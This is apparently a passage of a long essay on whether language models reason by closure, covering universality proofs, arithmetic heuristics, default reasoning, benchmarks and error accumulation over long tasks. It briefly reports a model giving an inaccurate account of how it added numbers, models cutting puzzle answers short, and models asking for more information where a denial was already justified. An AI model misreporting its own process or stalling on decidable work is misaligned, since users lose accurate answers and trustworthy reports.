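| 1 | 1, 0:H | 1 | 0:H 1 # 1 |
| 2 | 0:H, 1 | 1:I← | 1 # 1 1:I← |
| 3 | 1, # | 1 | # 1 1:I← 1 |
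| 4 | #, 1 | # | 1 1:I← 1 # |
| 5 | 1, 1:I← | 1:I | 1:I← 1 # 1:I |
| 6 | 1:I←, 1 | 1 | 1 # 1:I 1 |
| 7 | 1, # | 1 | # 1:I 1 1 |
| 8 | #, 1:I | # | 1:I 1 1 # |

In the second call, the model receives the system prompt and codes for "0:H" and "1", and has to return the code for "1:I←". This single rule application writes the symbol and changes the state, and calls 5 and 6 complete the move. Most of the other calls only copy a symbol to the end. After eight calls, the tape contains 1 1 1 and the head is on the first square in state I, as the instruction requires.

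Moving the head to the right takes much longer. Each rule replaces the first symbol of a pair based on the second, so a mark can only pass to the left. To reach the square on its right, it has to travel all the way round the circle. The system also leaves a fixed mark to record where the head started. Two other marks travel round the circle at different speeds until the slower one reaches the square to the right of the fixed mark. For a string of n symbols, a left move takes 2n calls and most right moves take n(n−1)² + 3n. With a thousand symbols, this is 2,000 calls for a left move and about 998 million for a right move. At a hundred calls per second, the right move would take almost four months.

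### What the proof needs

The simulation must be exact, because one wrong symbol can ruin the rest of the computation. Lewandowski and colleagues can guarantee this with only 1,857 tests because each call contains just the fixed prompt and two symbols. As long as the software always gives the same reply to the same text, the model will apply the rules correctly however long the computation runs. Ordinary written reasoning has no such guarantee, because each step follows a different text and errors can accumulate.

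The string must also be able to grow without limit, so it has to be stored outside the context window. Otherwise, the window could hold only finitely many different texts, and a model at temperature zero would eventually either stop or return to an earlier text and repeat itself forever. This objection should not carry too much weight, because it applies to every physical computer. People reasonably call a laptop a universal computer even though its memory is finite.

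A more important requirement is the program around the model, which sends the model the first two symbols of the string, adds the reply to the end, and moves on by one symbol. In ordinary use, a model continues the text it has just read, but here its reply goes to the end of a string whose middle it can't see. Schuurmans and colleagues concede that this way of generating text "might seem peculiar". They also prove that the system would not be universal if each call could add only one symbol, because the string would always stay the same length.

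Finally, somebody has to supply the prompt and the program. The system prompt contains all 1,857 rules, so the model only has to find the right one and copy its output. The initial string contains the algorithm to be run. Lewandowski and colleagues write that their result relies on no assumptions beyond the particular model. This is a fair contrast with earlier proofs, which needed specially chosen parameters or infinitely precise numbers. But the computer they prove universal also includes the store and the surrounding program.

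### Failures as a lack of programmability

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that if a language model is a universal computer, some prompt exists for every computable behaviour, so a failure shows only that nobody has found the right prompt. They call this a lack of programmability, meaning that the model is hard to direct. Other researchers have taken failures on particular tasks as evidence that language models cannot plan, reason logically or correct their own mistakes. Lewandowski and colleagues also hold that training doesn't add computational power but makes existing power easier to use, because people can give instructions in ordinary language.

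Part of this is right. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so failures alone cannot prove that a task is beyond it. Anyone who claims that language models cannot in principle carry out some computable procedure has to explain why the simulation would not count. They might, for instance, mean the model without the surrounding program.

Most sceptics, however, make a different claim. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts their arguments by whether the sceptic claims that human-level language is uncomputable, too slow to compute, impossible for such networks to represent, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, or not a matter of computation at all. Surprisingly many are about learning. For example, Guerzhoy thinks the argument that language models lack an internal model of the world is best understood as a claim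 that they can't learn one from text alone. A proof that Llama 4 can run any given program if given the right prompt does not address that claim.

The programmability reading also makes it too easy to explain failures away. Suppose a model cannot work out whether a chess position is winning. A user could help by prompting it with a complete chess program in the form that the Lag system requires, but then the user has supplied the knowledge of chess and the model has only looked up rules. If every failure on a computable task is a failure of prompting, no such failure can count as evidence about what the model is able to do, and we can no longer distinguish good models from bad ones by their abilities.

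Even Schuurmans does not suggest that training could make all this power available. In the abstract of the talk *Language Models and Computation*, Schuurmans (2025) said that attempts to make a model easier to direct after its main training face "severe computational limits".

### A property that untrained networks share

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested networks with random parameters, which had not been trained on any text. Such a network can't follow a prompt, so they trained two small additional networks to find a code for each of the 249 symbols. Given the codes for any pair with a rule, the random network had to produce the code for the right output. The random network stayed unchanged. They tried three types of network with 30 random starting points each, and once the vectors had 64 dimensions, every attempt succeeded.

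They take this as evidence that universality does not come from training. But the random network contains no information about the rules and there was no system prompt, so that information must have come from the learned code. A device much simpler than a neural network can also pass. Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each symbol from the three before it, is enough. Guerzhoy writes that no such table can add two numbers of arbitrary length. Both are right, because Guerzhoy has ordinary text generation in mind, while Schuurmans and colleagues make the table universal by adding the growing string and the program that moves along it.

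The main objection to using the proof as evidence about inference is that an untrained network, which has learned nothing about rain, streets or anything else, passes the same test as Llama 4. Passing therefore does not show what Llama 4 infers from what it has learned. Or suppose a developer trains two models, one on a text that contains P and P→Q and one on a text with neither. Both might execute all 1,857 rules perfectly, but if only the first can output that the street is wet, universality does not explain the difference.

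A defender could reply that the proof was only meant to show that nothing prevents a model from inferring the closure of the facts it knows. If the model can state each fact, a program could collect them in the string and use the model to run a reasoning algorithm on them. Given enough time, the combined system would infer their closure. This is correct, but getting the facts out of the model is the difficult part, and the proof never uses anything the model learned about the world. The evidence that models can combine their own knowledge in writing comes from experiments such as the one on Russ and Hay, where models answered most two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the intermediate step.

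The proof supports only the weakest of the three senses of "the model can infer R", that some prompt and some budget would yield R. Even then, the prompt or the string has to supply the premises and the method, so the proof shows that the system can compute R from what somebody gives it. It does not show that the model would answer reliably when a user asks in ordinary words whether the street is slippery, or that it would warn a cyclist who had not asked.

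## Steps that are rules of thumb and conclusions that are withdrawn

Premise (1) of the composition argument, that each reasoning step is a computable function, holds for a language model, but it doesn't specify which function the model computes. A theorist who lists "add two numbers" among a model's steps assumes that the model returns the sum of any two numbers. The model's actual function may match addition on numbers that are common in its training text and differ from it on others. If so, the closure the theorist worked out is not the closure of the model's actual steps.

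### A rule that works up to 48

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that is often right on familiar inputs but is not guaranteed to be right on others. For example, one heuristic for recognising primes is to call a number above 5 prime if it is odd, does not end in 5, and has digits that don't add up to a multiple of 3. This rule checks only for the factors 2, 3 and 5. Every composite number from 7 to 48 has at least one of these factors, so the rule is right about all 42 numbers in that range. It first fails at 49, which is 7 × 7.

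Let f square a number, and let g call a number prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. An examiner tests an agent on f and g separately, using the numbers from 7 to 48, and finds no mistakes. The examiner then asks the agent to square each number and say whether the result is prime. The right answer is always no, but the agent answers yes for the 12 primes among the 42 numbers, because their squares aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. It therefore scores 71% on the combined task.

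The composite g∘f can fail only if f is wrong about x or g is wrong about f(x), so its error rate is at most the sum of those two rates. The examiner never measured the second rate, which is g's error rate on f's outputs. If every number is at most k times as common among f's outputs as it was in the test of g, then g's error rate on those outputs is at most k times its rate in the test. In the example, none of f's outputs appeared in the test of g, so no such k exists.

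Heuristics do compose safely if every step is right on some set D of inputs and always returns a result in D. Every chain that starts in D is then right, however long it is. The numbers from 7 to 48 fail this condition because their squares fall outside that range. Column addition meets it because each step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. There are only 200 such inputs, so an examiner could test them all. Llama 4 simulated a universal machine reliably for the same reason, since each call used one of 1,857 rules that the researchers had checked.

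### How language models add in one pass

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without written steps. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for a different sum, and measured how much this changed the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the answer takes shape in the feed-forward parts of the middle and later layers. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. (A neuron here is one of the numbers that a feed-forward part computes along the way.)

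Most of these neurons follow a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of answers in that range. Some others are active when the first number is even. No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. If one neuron raises the probability of numbers from 150 to 180, another of numbers that end in 8, and a third of numbers with a 5 in the tens place, then 158 is the only number that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

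Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that fit the pattern by 29 points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. The model still answered many of the affected sums correctly because other neurons supported the same answer. With all neurons active, the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of heuristics, and a user probably can't tell which sums will go wrong just by looking at the numbers in them.

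Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced similar steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of steps arrives at a rough total of about 92. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the combination is exact as long as the rough total is off by less than 5. If the error grew in proportion to the total, the method would become unreliable somewhere above 150, unless the model also worked out the tens digit separately. (Asked how it got 95, the model describes carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Its own account is therefore poor evidence about which step it took.)

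Llama models have similar parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the neurons mostly keep the same role whether a calculation is written in symbols, words or code, though less so for division.

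### When partial rules add up to a method

Partial rules can also together form a systematic procedure. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an "addition module" in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The module represents a number by its remainders when divided by several other numbers, including 2, 5 and 10, and adds the remainders separately. For 6 + 8, it gets remainders of 0, 4 and 4 for those three divisors, which are the remainders of 14. The model uses the same module for dates. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

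The module consists of 28 neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Goodfire switched them off or reversed their signs. On one question about flight times, accuracy fell from 86% to as low as 17%, depending on the intervention. Changing the month that the model names was harder, and Goodfire had to strengthen the signals to many times their natural size to do it. Goodfire concedes that its account is incomplete.

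The two descriptions are compatible. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that the addition circuit consists of parallel computations, each ambiguous alone, which together single out one answer. For closure, the range over which they do so matters more. The largest divisor the module uses is 100, and all the others divide 100. The numbers 14 and 114 therefore leave the same remainder for every divisor, and the module alone cannot distinguish them. The model may keep track of the hundreds elsewhere, but a reasoner that adds repeatedly will eventually leave any fixed range. A model that writes out column addition avoids this problem because each step involves at most two digits and a carry.

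### Conclusions that a new fact removes

Closure would be a poor description of reasoning with rules that have exceptions even if every step were perfectly reliable. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies. They withdraw that conclusion if they are also told that Tweety is a penguin. Since closure is monotone, no closure operator can include "Tweety flies" for the first set of premises and omit it for the second. In the case of the dry street, a person gives up one of the premises, whereas here they still accept that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly.

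Default reasoning depends on what is missing from the premises as well as on what they contain. We could try to keep the reasoning monotone by restating the rule as "if x is a bird and not an exception, then x flies". Modus ponens would then never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but it would need the premise that Tweety is not an exception, which nobody has supplied. People assume that premise because they know of nothing against it.

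Prompts often work this way too, since a later instruction can override a default that an earlier one set. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) models a prompt as a probability distribution over possible situations, and counts a statement as entailed if it has probability 1. In this model, the statements that any single prompt entails are closed under logical consequence, but adding text to the prompt can remove some of them. The threshold has to be 1 for closure to hold, because if 90% were enough, two statements could each pass while the probability that both are true was only 80%.

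Exceptions undermine the guarantee that an unlimited reasoner provided for the developer who deletes text to keep Q from a model. That guarantee relied on fewer premises never leading to more conclusions, but under default reasoning, deleting a premise can add conclusions. Suppose that a model assumes by default that rain makes a street wet, and that its training text contains "it is raining" and "the street has a roof over it". If the developer deletes the sentence about the roof, the model may now conclude that the street is wet.

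### Contradictory premises

In classical logic, a contradictory set of premises entails every statement. Suppose one page of the training text states P and another states "not P". From P, we may infer "P or S" for any S. From "P or S" and "not P", we may infer S, which could be "the trams are late" or its negation.

The training text of a large model surely contains many contradictions, such as two different birth years for the same person, so its closure under ordinary logic contains every statement. The closure is still an upper bound on what a weaker reasoner can infer, but it excludes nothing. Deleting Q and P→Q no longer guarantees anything, because Q follows from any contradiction that remains. The closure is even worse as a description of a model's behaviour, since a model that has read two birth years for a composer does not start asserting unrelated claims, such as that the trams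 are late.

A theorist can avoid this by allowing fewer steps. A reasoner limited to modus ponens can hold both Q and "not Q" without inferring anything unrelated from the pair. Many paraconsistent logics drop one of the two steps in the argument above. Datalog's basic rules cannot express "not", so no contradiction can arise. Each restriction also removes some inferences that are good when the premises are consistent.

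### What a missing fact means

A program that has computed a closure still needs a rule for handling statements outside it. Suppose a company lets a service go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record for Service F shows that it passed its tests but does not mention approval, so "Service F may go live" is not in the closure. The statement is unknown under the open-world assumption, which treats the record as possibly incomplete. It is false under the closed-world assumption, which treats the record as complete. Under the local closed-world assumption, it is false only if somebody has declared the record complete for that kind of statement.

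*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models follow these rules. It has 320 scenarios of this kind, each presented under all three assumptions, for 960 questions. The prompt tells the model to apply the rules until nothing new follows and then to treat the missing statements as the stated assumption requires. In 192 scenarios, the right answer depends on the assumption. In the other 128, the statement either follows from the rules or appears in the record as false, so the answer is the same under all three.

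The second column of figures in the table covers the 192 scenarios, and a model gets credit only for answering all three versions correctly. The third covers questions in which the record is complete only for the relevant kind of statement, so the answer is "false". The last column comes from a separate test with 100 dialogues.

| Model | All questions | All three versions right | Locally complete record | False withdrawn wrongly |
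|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 97.3% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 4.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0.0% |

A program that always treated missing statements the same way would score 70% on all the questions and 0% in the next column. The published figures also imply that every model handled at least 97% of the 128 unchanging scenarios correctly, so the models could compute these small closures. Their mistakes came afterwards, when they had to decide what a missing statement meant. Their most common mistake was answering "unknown" although the prompt declared the record complete.

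In the dialogues, the facts stayed the same and only the declaration of completeness changed. The record was declared incomplete in the first turn, complete in the second, and complete for fewer kinds of statement in the third. When a change required a new answer, every model gave it at least 99% of the time, so the models could withdraw conclusions as default reasoning requires. In half of the dialogues, the declaration in the third turn still covered the statement in question and the answer should have stayed "false", but several models went back to "unknown", withdrawing a conclusion that still held.

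In another version of the test, the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the record already justified a denial, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in 22% of cases and Llama 4 Scout in 46%.

The benchmark uses simple English sentences from templates, so it measures whether models follow a stated rule, not how they handle real records. Belardinelli and colleagues did not test the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Since Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes, the other models' failures do not show a limit of language models in general.

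The researchers ran each test three times because hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. One cause is that servers process several users' requests together. The differences were small, but they mean that a hosted model's answer is a function of its inputs only if those inputs include other users' requests.

### Leaving the closure to a program

If a model's own steps are unreliable, a symbolic program can take them instead. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the model reads a text and suggests facts and rules. A second component checks whether the text supports each suggestion, and a solver then computes what follows. For example, if the text supports P and P→Q, the solver derives Q and records the derivation.

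The model may suggest only certain kinds of facts, never the conclusion of a rule. Otherwise it could guess a rule's conclusion, Q, and enter it as a premise, and the solver would accept the guess. With this restriction, Q can enter the system only when a rule is applied.

The main test used 240 legal questions that each need two to four steps. Some questions are missing one link of the chain, so the conclusion does not follow. The table gives results for one language model, K3.

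| Method | All questions | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| The same, with the relevant rules supplied | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Model and solver | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Full system with checks | 97.1% | 98.3% |

Li and colleagues examined twelve failures of the methods without checks and found that each answer had skipped exactly one link. The model had evidently treated a chain that looked complete as complete, a heuristic that works whenever no link has been removed.

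Nearly all of the improvement came from the solver. The checks are there to withhold doubtful answers. On a set of questions about contracts, DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in two separate readings 252 times. Checking the facts against the text again removed 63 of these wrong answers, along with 51 correct ones. Asking twice can catch random slips, but not a misreading that the model repeats each time. On the legal questions, DeepSeek scored 7.9 points lower with the full system than without it, which Li and colleagues attribute to shared misreadings.

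The formal guarantee covers only Horn rules ("if A and B, then C") over a finite set of possible statements, so membership in the closure is decidable, as it is for Datalog. It also assumes that the component that checks the text makes no mistakes. Li and colleagues have not established this for ordinary language.

While the accepted premises stay the same, the program only adds conclusions to the closure. If a user removes a premise, the program deletes every stored conclusion whose derivation used it. This is enough when a premise turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't provide default reasoning, because a Horn rule cannot have "and x is not an exception" as a condition that holds whenever nobody has mentioned an exception.

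Closure accurately models what this system infers from the premises it has accepted. We learn little from it about the language model inside the system, which only reads the text and suggests premises.

### Whether to call it reasoning

Some researchers conclude from failures like these that language models do not reason at all. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, notes that common definitions describe reasoning as logical, systematic thinking. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token based on a limited stretch of text, which makes it a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Training rewards the model for matching the statistics of text and enforces no rule of logic. Højer therefore attributes logical-looking output to regularities in the data, and prefers the statistical term "inference".

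Højer proposes two measurements that would make the dispute more precise. The first is how much a model's predictions shift when a change to the prompt, such as reordering the premises or adding an irrelevant detail, leaves the logic intact. Højer cites papers from 2024 and 2025 that found logical failures in language models, including sensitivity to irrelevant changes, but newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The *ClosureBench* scenarios also contain irrelevant material, and Llama 4 Maverick still answered 99.9% of the questions correctly. This result is encouraging, although the scenarios use template sentences, which are an easy case.

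The second measurement is the probability that a model gives to a conclusion after reading premises that entail it, for instance by modus ponens. Højer's definition is flawed because the premises may entail more than one conclusion. For example, P, P→Q and P→R entail both Q and R. These cannot both have a probability near 1 as the continuation, so even a perfect reasoner would score badly. The measurement works if the prompt asks about one particular conclusion.

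The argument from Markov chains fails because it applies equally to a laptop running a theorem prover. The laptop has finitely many possible states, and each state depends only on the one before, so it is also a Markov chain. Yet every step it takes is logically valid.

Højer's point about training is better, because nothing in the training objective guarantees that a model will follow logical rules. But training can produce a mechanism that follows them without enforcing it, as the addition module suggests. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes another example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates a representation of Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model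 must have been using the intermediate result, though it also had a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to define reasoning. If it means following logical rules without exception, people do not reason either. Harman's looser account, in which reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, also covers giving up a belief about Tweety. Language models do something similar when they combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or when they change an answer after a new declaration. Premise (1) requires the strict sense if the theorist's list of steps includes exact operations such as addition, because the model must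 then be right on every input that a chain might produce.

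## How errors accumulate over a chain of steps

Premise (3) could be weakened to allow for errors in a language model's steps, so that a reasoner that is probably right about f and probably right about g is probably right about g∘f. This weaker premise works well enough for two fairly reliable steps, but it fails for long chains because "probably right" is not closed under composition. How quickly it fails depends on whether the errors tend to occur together and whether the reasoner can repair them.

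### Premises that are each probably true

Suppose the premises P, P→Q and Q→R each have a probability of 95%. R follows from them by modus ponens, so it can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%, so R has a probability of at least 85%. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that in every valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion (the probability that it is false) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

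With ten premises at 95%, the bound guarantees only 50%. This is the worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are false independently of each other, all ten are true with a probability of 60%. If they are always true together or false together, the figure is 95%. (The conclusion may also be true although a premise is false. The street might be slippery because somebody spilled oil on it.)

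Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, concerns someone who accepts every statement that has a probability of at least 99%, and also accepts whatever follows from the statements they accept. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, they accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. They must then also accept that no ticket will win, which they know is false. Each statement about a ticket has an uncertainty of only 0.1%, but here the uncertainties add up to 100%.

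In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes. This seems sensible, because if the book makes 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 5%. Yet the author's beliefs, including the one in the preface, cannot all be true.

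Kyburg responded by rejecting the rule that someone who accepts two statements should also accept their combination. An inference from a single premise is safe, because the conclusion is always at least as probable as the premise that entails it. Probability can fall only when premises are combined, which a reasoner that computes a closure does in every round.

### Chains of unreliable steps

Adams's theorem allows for uncertain premises but assumes that every step is valid. If a step can go wrong too, we can treat "this step went right" as one more premise. A hundred steps that each fail 1% of the time have a total uncertainty of 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. The chance that every step goes right is 0% if exactly one step fails in every run, 99% if all the failures happen in the same runs, and 0.99^100, or about 37%, if the errors are independent.

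Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the chain, then the length at which the chance of success falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing a chain of about 69 steps. At 99.9% the length is about 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is about 6,900. An even chance over 1,000 steps requires 99.93% per step. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a model's score on a test of single steps, so progress may seem to have stalled even though the model can now complete chains ten times as long.

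People have also used the formula to argue that language models must fail at long tasks. Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested models on problems such as multiplying large numbers and presented compounding errors as a basic limit of transformers. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objects that such arguments assume a model cannot notice its limitations and adapt to them. The formula does assume that every error is permanent, which needs to be tested for each system.

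### Puzzles with hundreds of moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out long reasoning, including versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose length the experimenters could vary. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Just before that point, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

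Accumulated errors are enough to explain the sudden fall in accuracy, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve the puzzle 53% of the time with seven disks, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and less than 1% with ten. The shorter answers are harder to explain by accumulated errors.

Lawsen found a serious mistake in another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted every answer to these unsolvable versions as a failure, so we can't use those results to judge the models.

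Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. At ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which is within the 64,000-token limit that Shojaee and colleagues set for the Claude and DeepSeek models. Most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models choose to stop early, since one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) similarly suggests that a model writes less when it predicts that it cannot finish within the limit.

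Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. This is good evidence that they know the method. But closure also requires a reasoner to carry out the steps, and the test doesn't show whether the models could do that, because an ordinary computer would make the 32,767 moves.

### Adding up a long list

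Sinha and colleagues designed a task that separates carrying out a plan from making one. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model has all the knowledge it needs and never has to decide what to do next.

Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written-out reasoning, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would take about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate was wrong.

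The decline may occur because the growing text makes the task harder, or because the model imitates mistakes in its earlier answers. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models did worse as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected than small ones. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were unaffected by the errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

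This effect cannot explain the first mistake in a run, because a model that has made no mistakes has none to imitate. It therefore doesn't change the chance of a run with no errors, which is the product of the chances that each step is right given that all the steps before it were right. The effect reduces the chance of recovering from a mistake, because a model correcting an earlier mistake has to do so while reading text that contains it.

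In another test, the models had to add up a long list of numbers in a single turn. The table gives the longest list that each model added correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy per number this implies if errors are independent.

| Model | Numbers added | Implied accuracy per number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
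| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

These models wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers. The models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Sinha and colleagues point out that addition is not inherently sequential, since a model can add parts of the list separately and combine the results. Success at it is therefore necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long chains in general.

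### Whether the risk stays constant during a task

Most real tasks do not come with a list of steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents (language models that can use tools such as a command line), measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

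In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure for every minute a task would take a human. Its chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

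| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The first two rows use METR's original set of tasks. The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but too high by a factor of more than three for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, the margin of error is too wide to tell whether the prediction is accurate.

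Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-risk model in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with curves of the form

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where t is the length of the task, s depends on how capable the agent is, and k describes how the risk changes. If k is 1 the risk is constant, and if k is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. For AI agents k was about 0.6, and for people 0.37. A value of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is much closer to the measured 27 but still too high. Ord found the discrepancy puzzling, and noted that there is little data on any single model.

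Success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. If the risk did fall, an agent that got through the difficult beginning of a long chain would probably finish. But the risk can also seem to fall because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and on (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 41%, of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same 50% chance of success per hour, it would succeed on only 25% of two-hour tasks. The risk therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord noted this possibility in 2025.

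Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to complete a two-hour task as to succeed in both of two separate attempts at a one-hour task of the same difficulty (41% in the paper's example). If the risk falls during a task, agents should succeed more often on the two-hour task than on both one-hour attempts, and if it rises, less often.

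Zhao found no model in METR's data for which the evidence clearly pointed to a falling risk. For all five of the most capable models in the original release, including Claude Opus 4.5, it pointed to a rising risk. In the newer release, this result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that separate attempts at a task are independent and that longer tasks are not harder per hour, and either assumption could be wrong. Zhao also reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and the writing. The constant-risk model predicts Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon poorly, but nobody yet knows whether the risk within a task rises, falls or stays the same.

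### Checking and going back

The formula for H assumes that a mistake can never be undone. A reasoner that can detect mistakes and try again does much better, especially if it checks often. Suppose a chain has 1,000 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and the check never errs. If the reasoner checks only at the end, it needs about 23,000 attempts on average. If it checks after every 100 steps and returns to the last point that passed, it needs an average of 2.7 attempts per block, or about 2,700 steps in total.

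Imperfect checks also help. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong steps, and the reasoner repeats any step that fails. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. If the check also rejects some correct steps, the reasoner wastes time but still gets the right answer.

Checking works best when it is easier than the original step. For example, multiplying two proposed prime factors of an RSA key is far easier than finding them. Other steps are as hard to check as to take. In the Tower of Hanoi, it is easy to see whether a move is legal, but a legal move may still lead away from the solution.

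A language model that backtracks should probably also delete the text it has abandoned. When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns from the conversation, models that answered directly were less misled by their own mistakes. Telling them to verify their answers was not enough.

### A million steps without an error

A reasoner can also take each step several times and keep the most common result. If three independent attempts are each right 99% of the time, at least two of them are right 99.97% of the time. Over 100 steps, this raises the chance of making no errors from 37% to 97%, but takes three times the computation.

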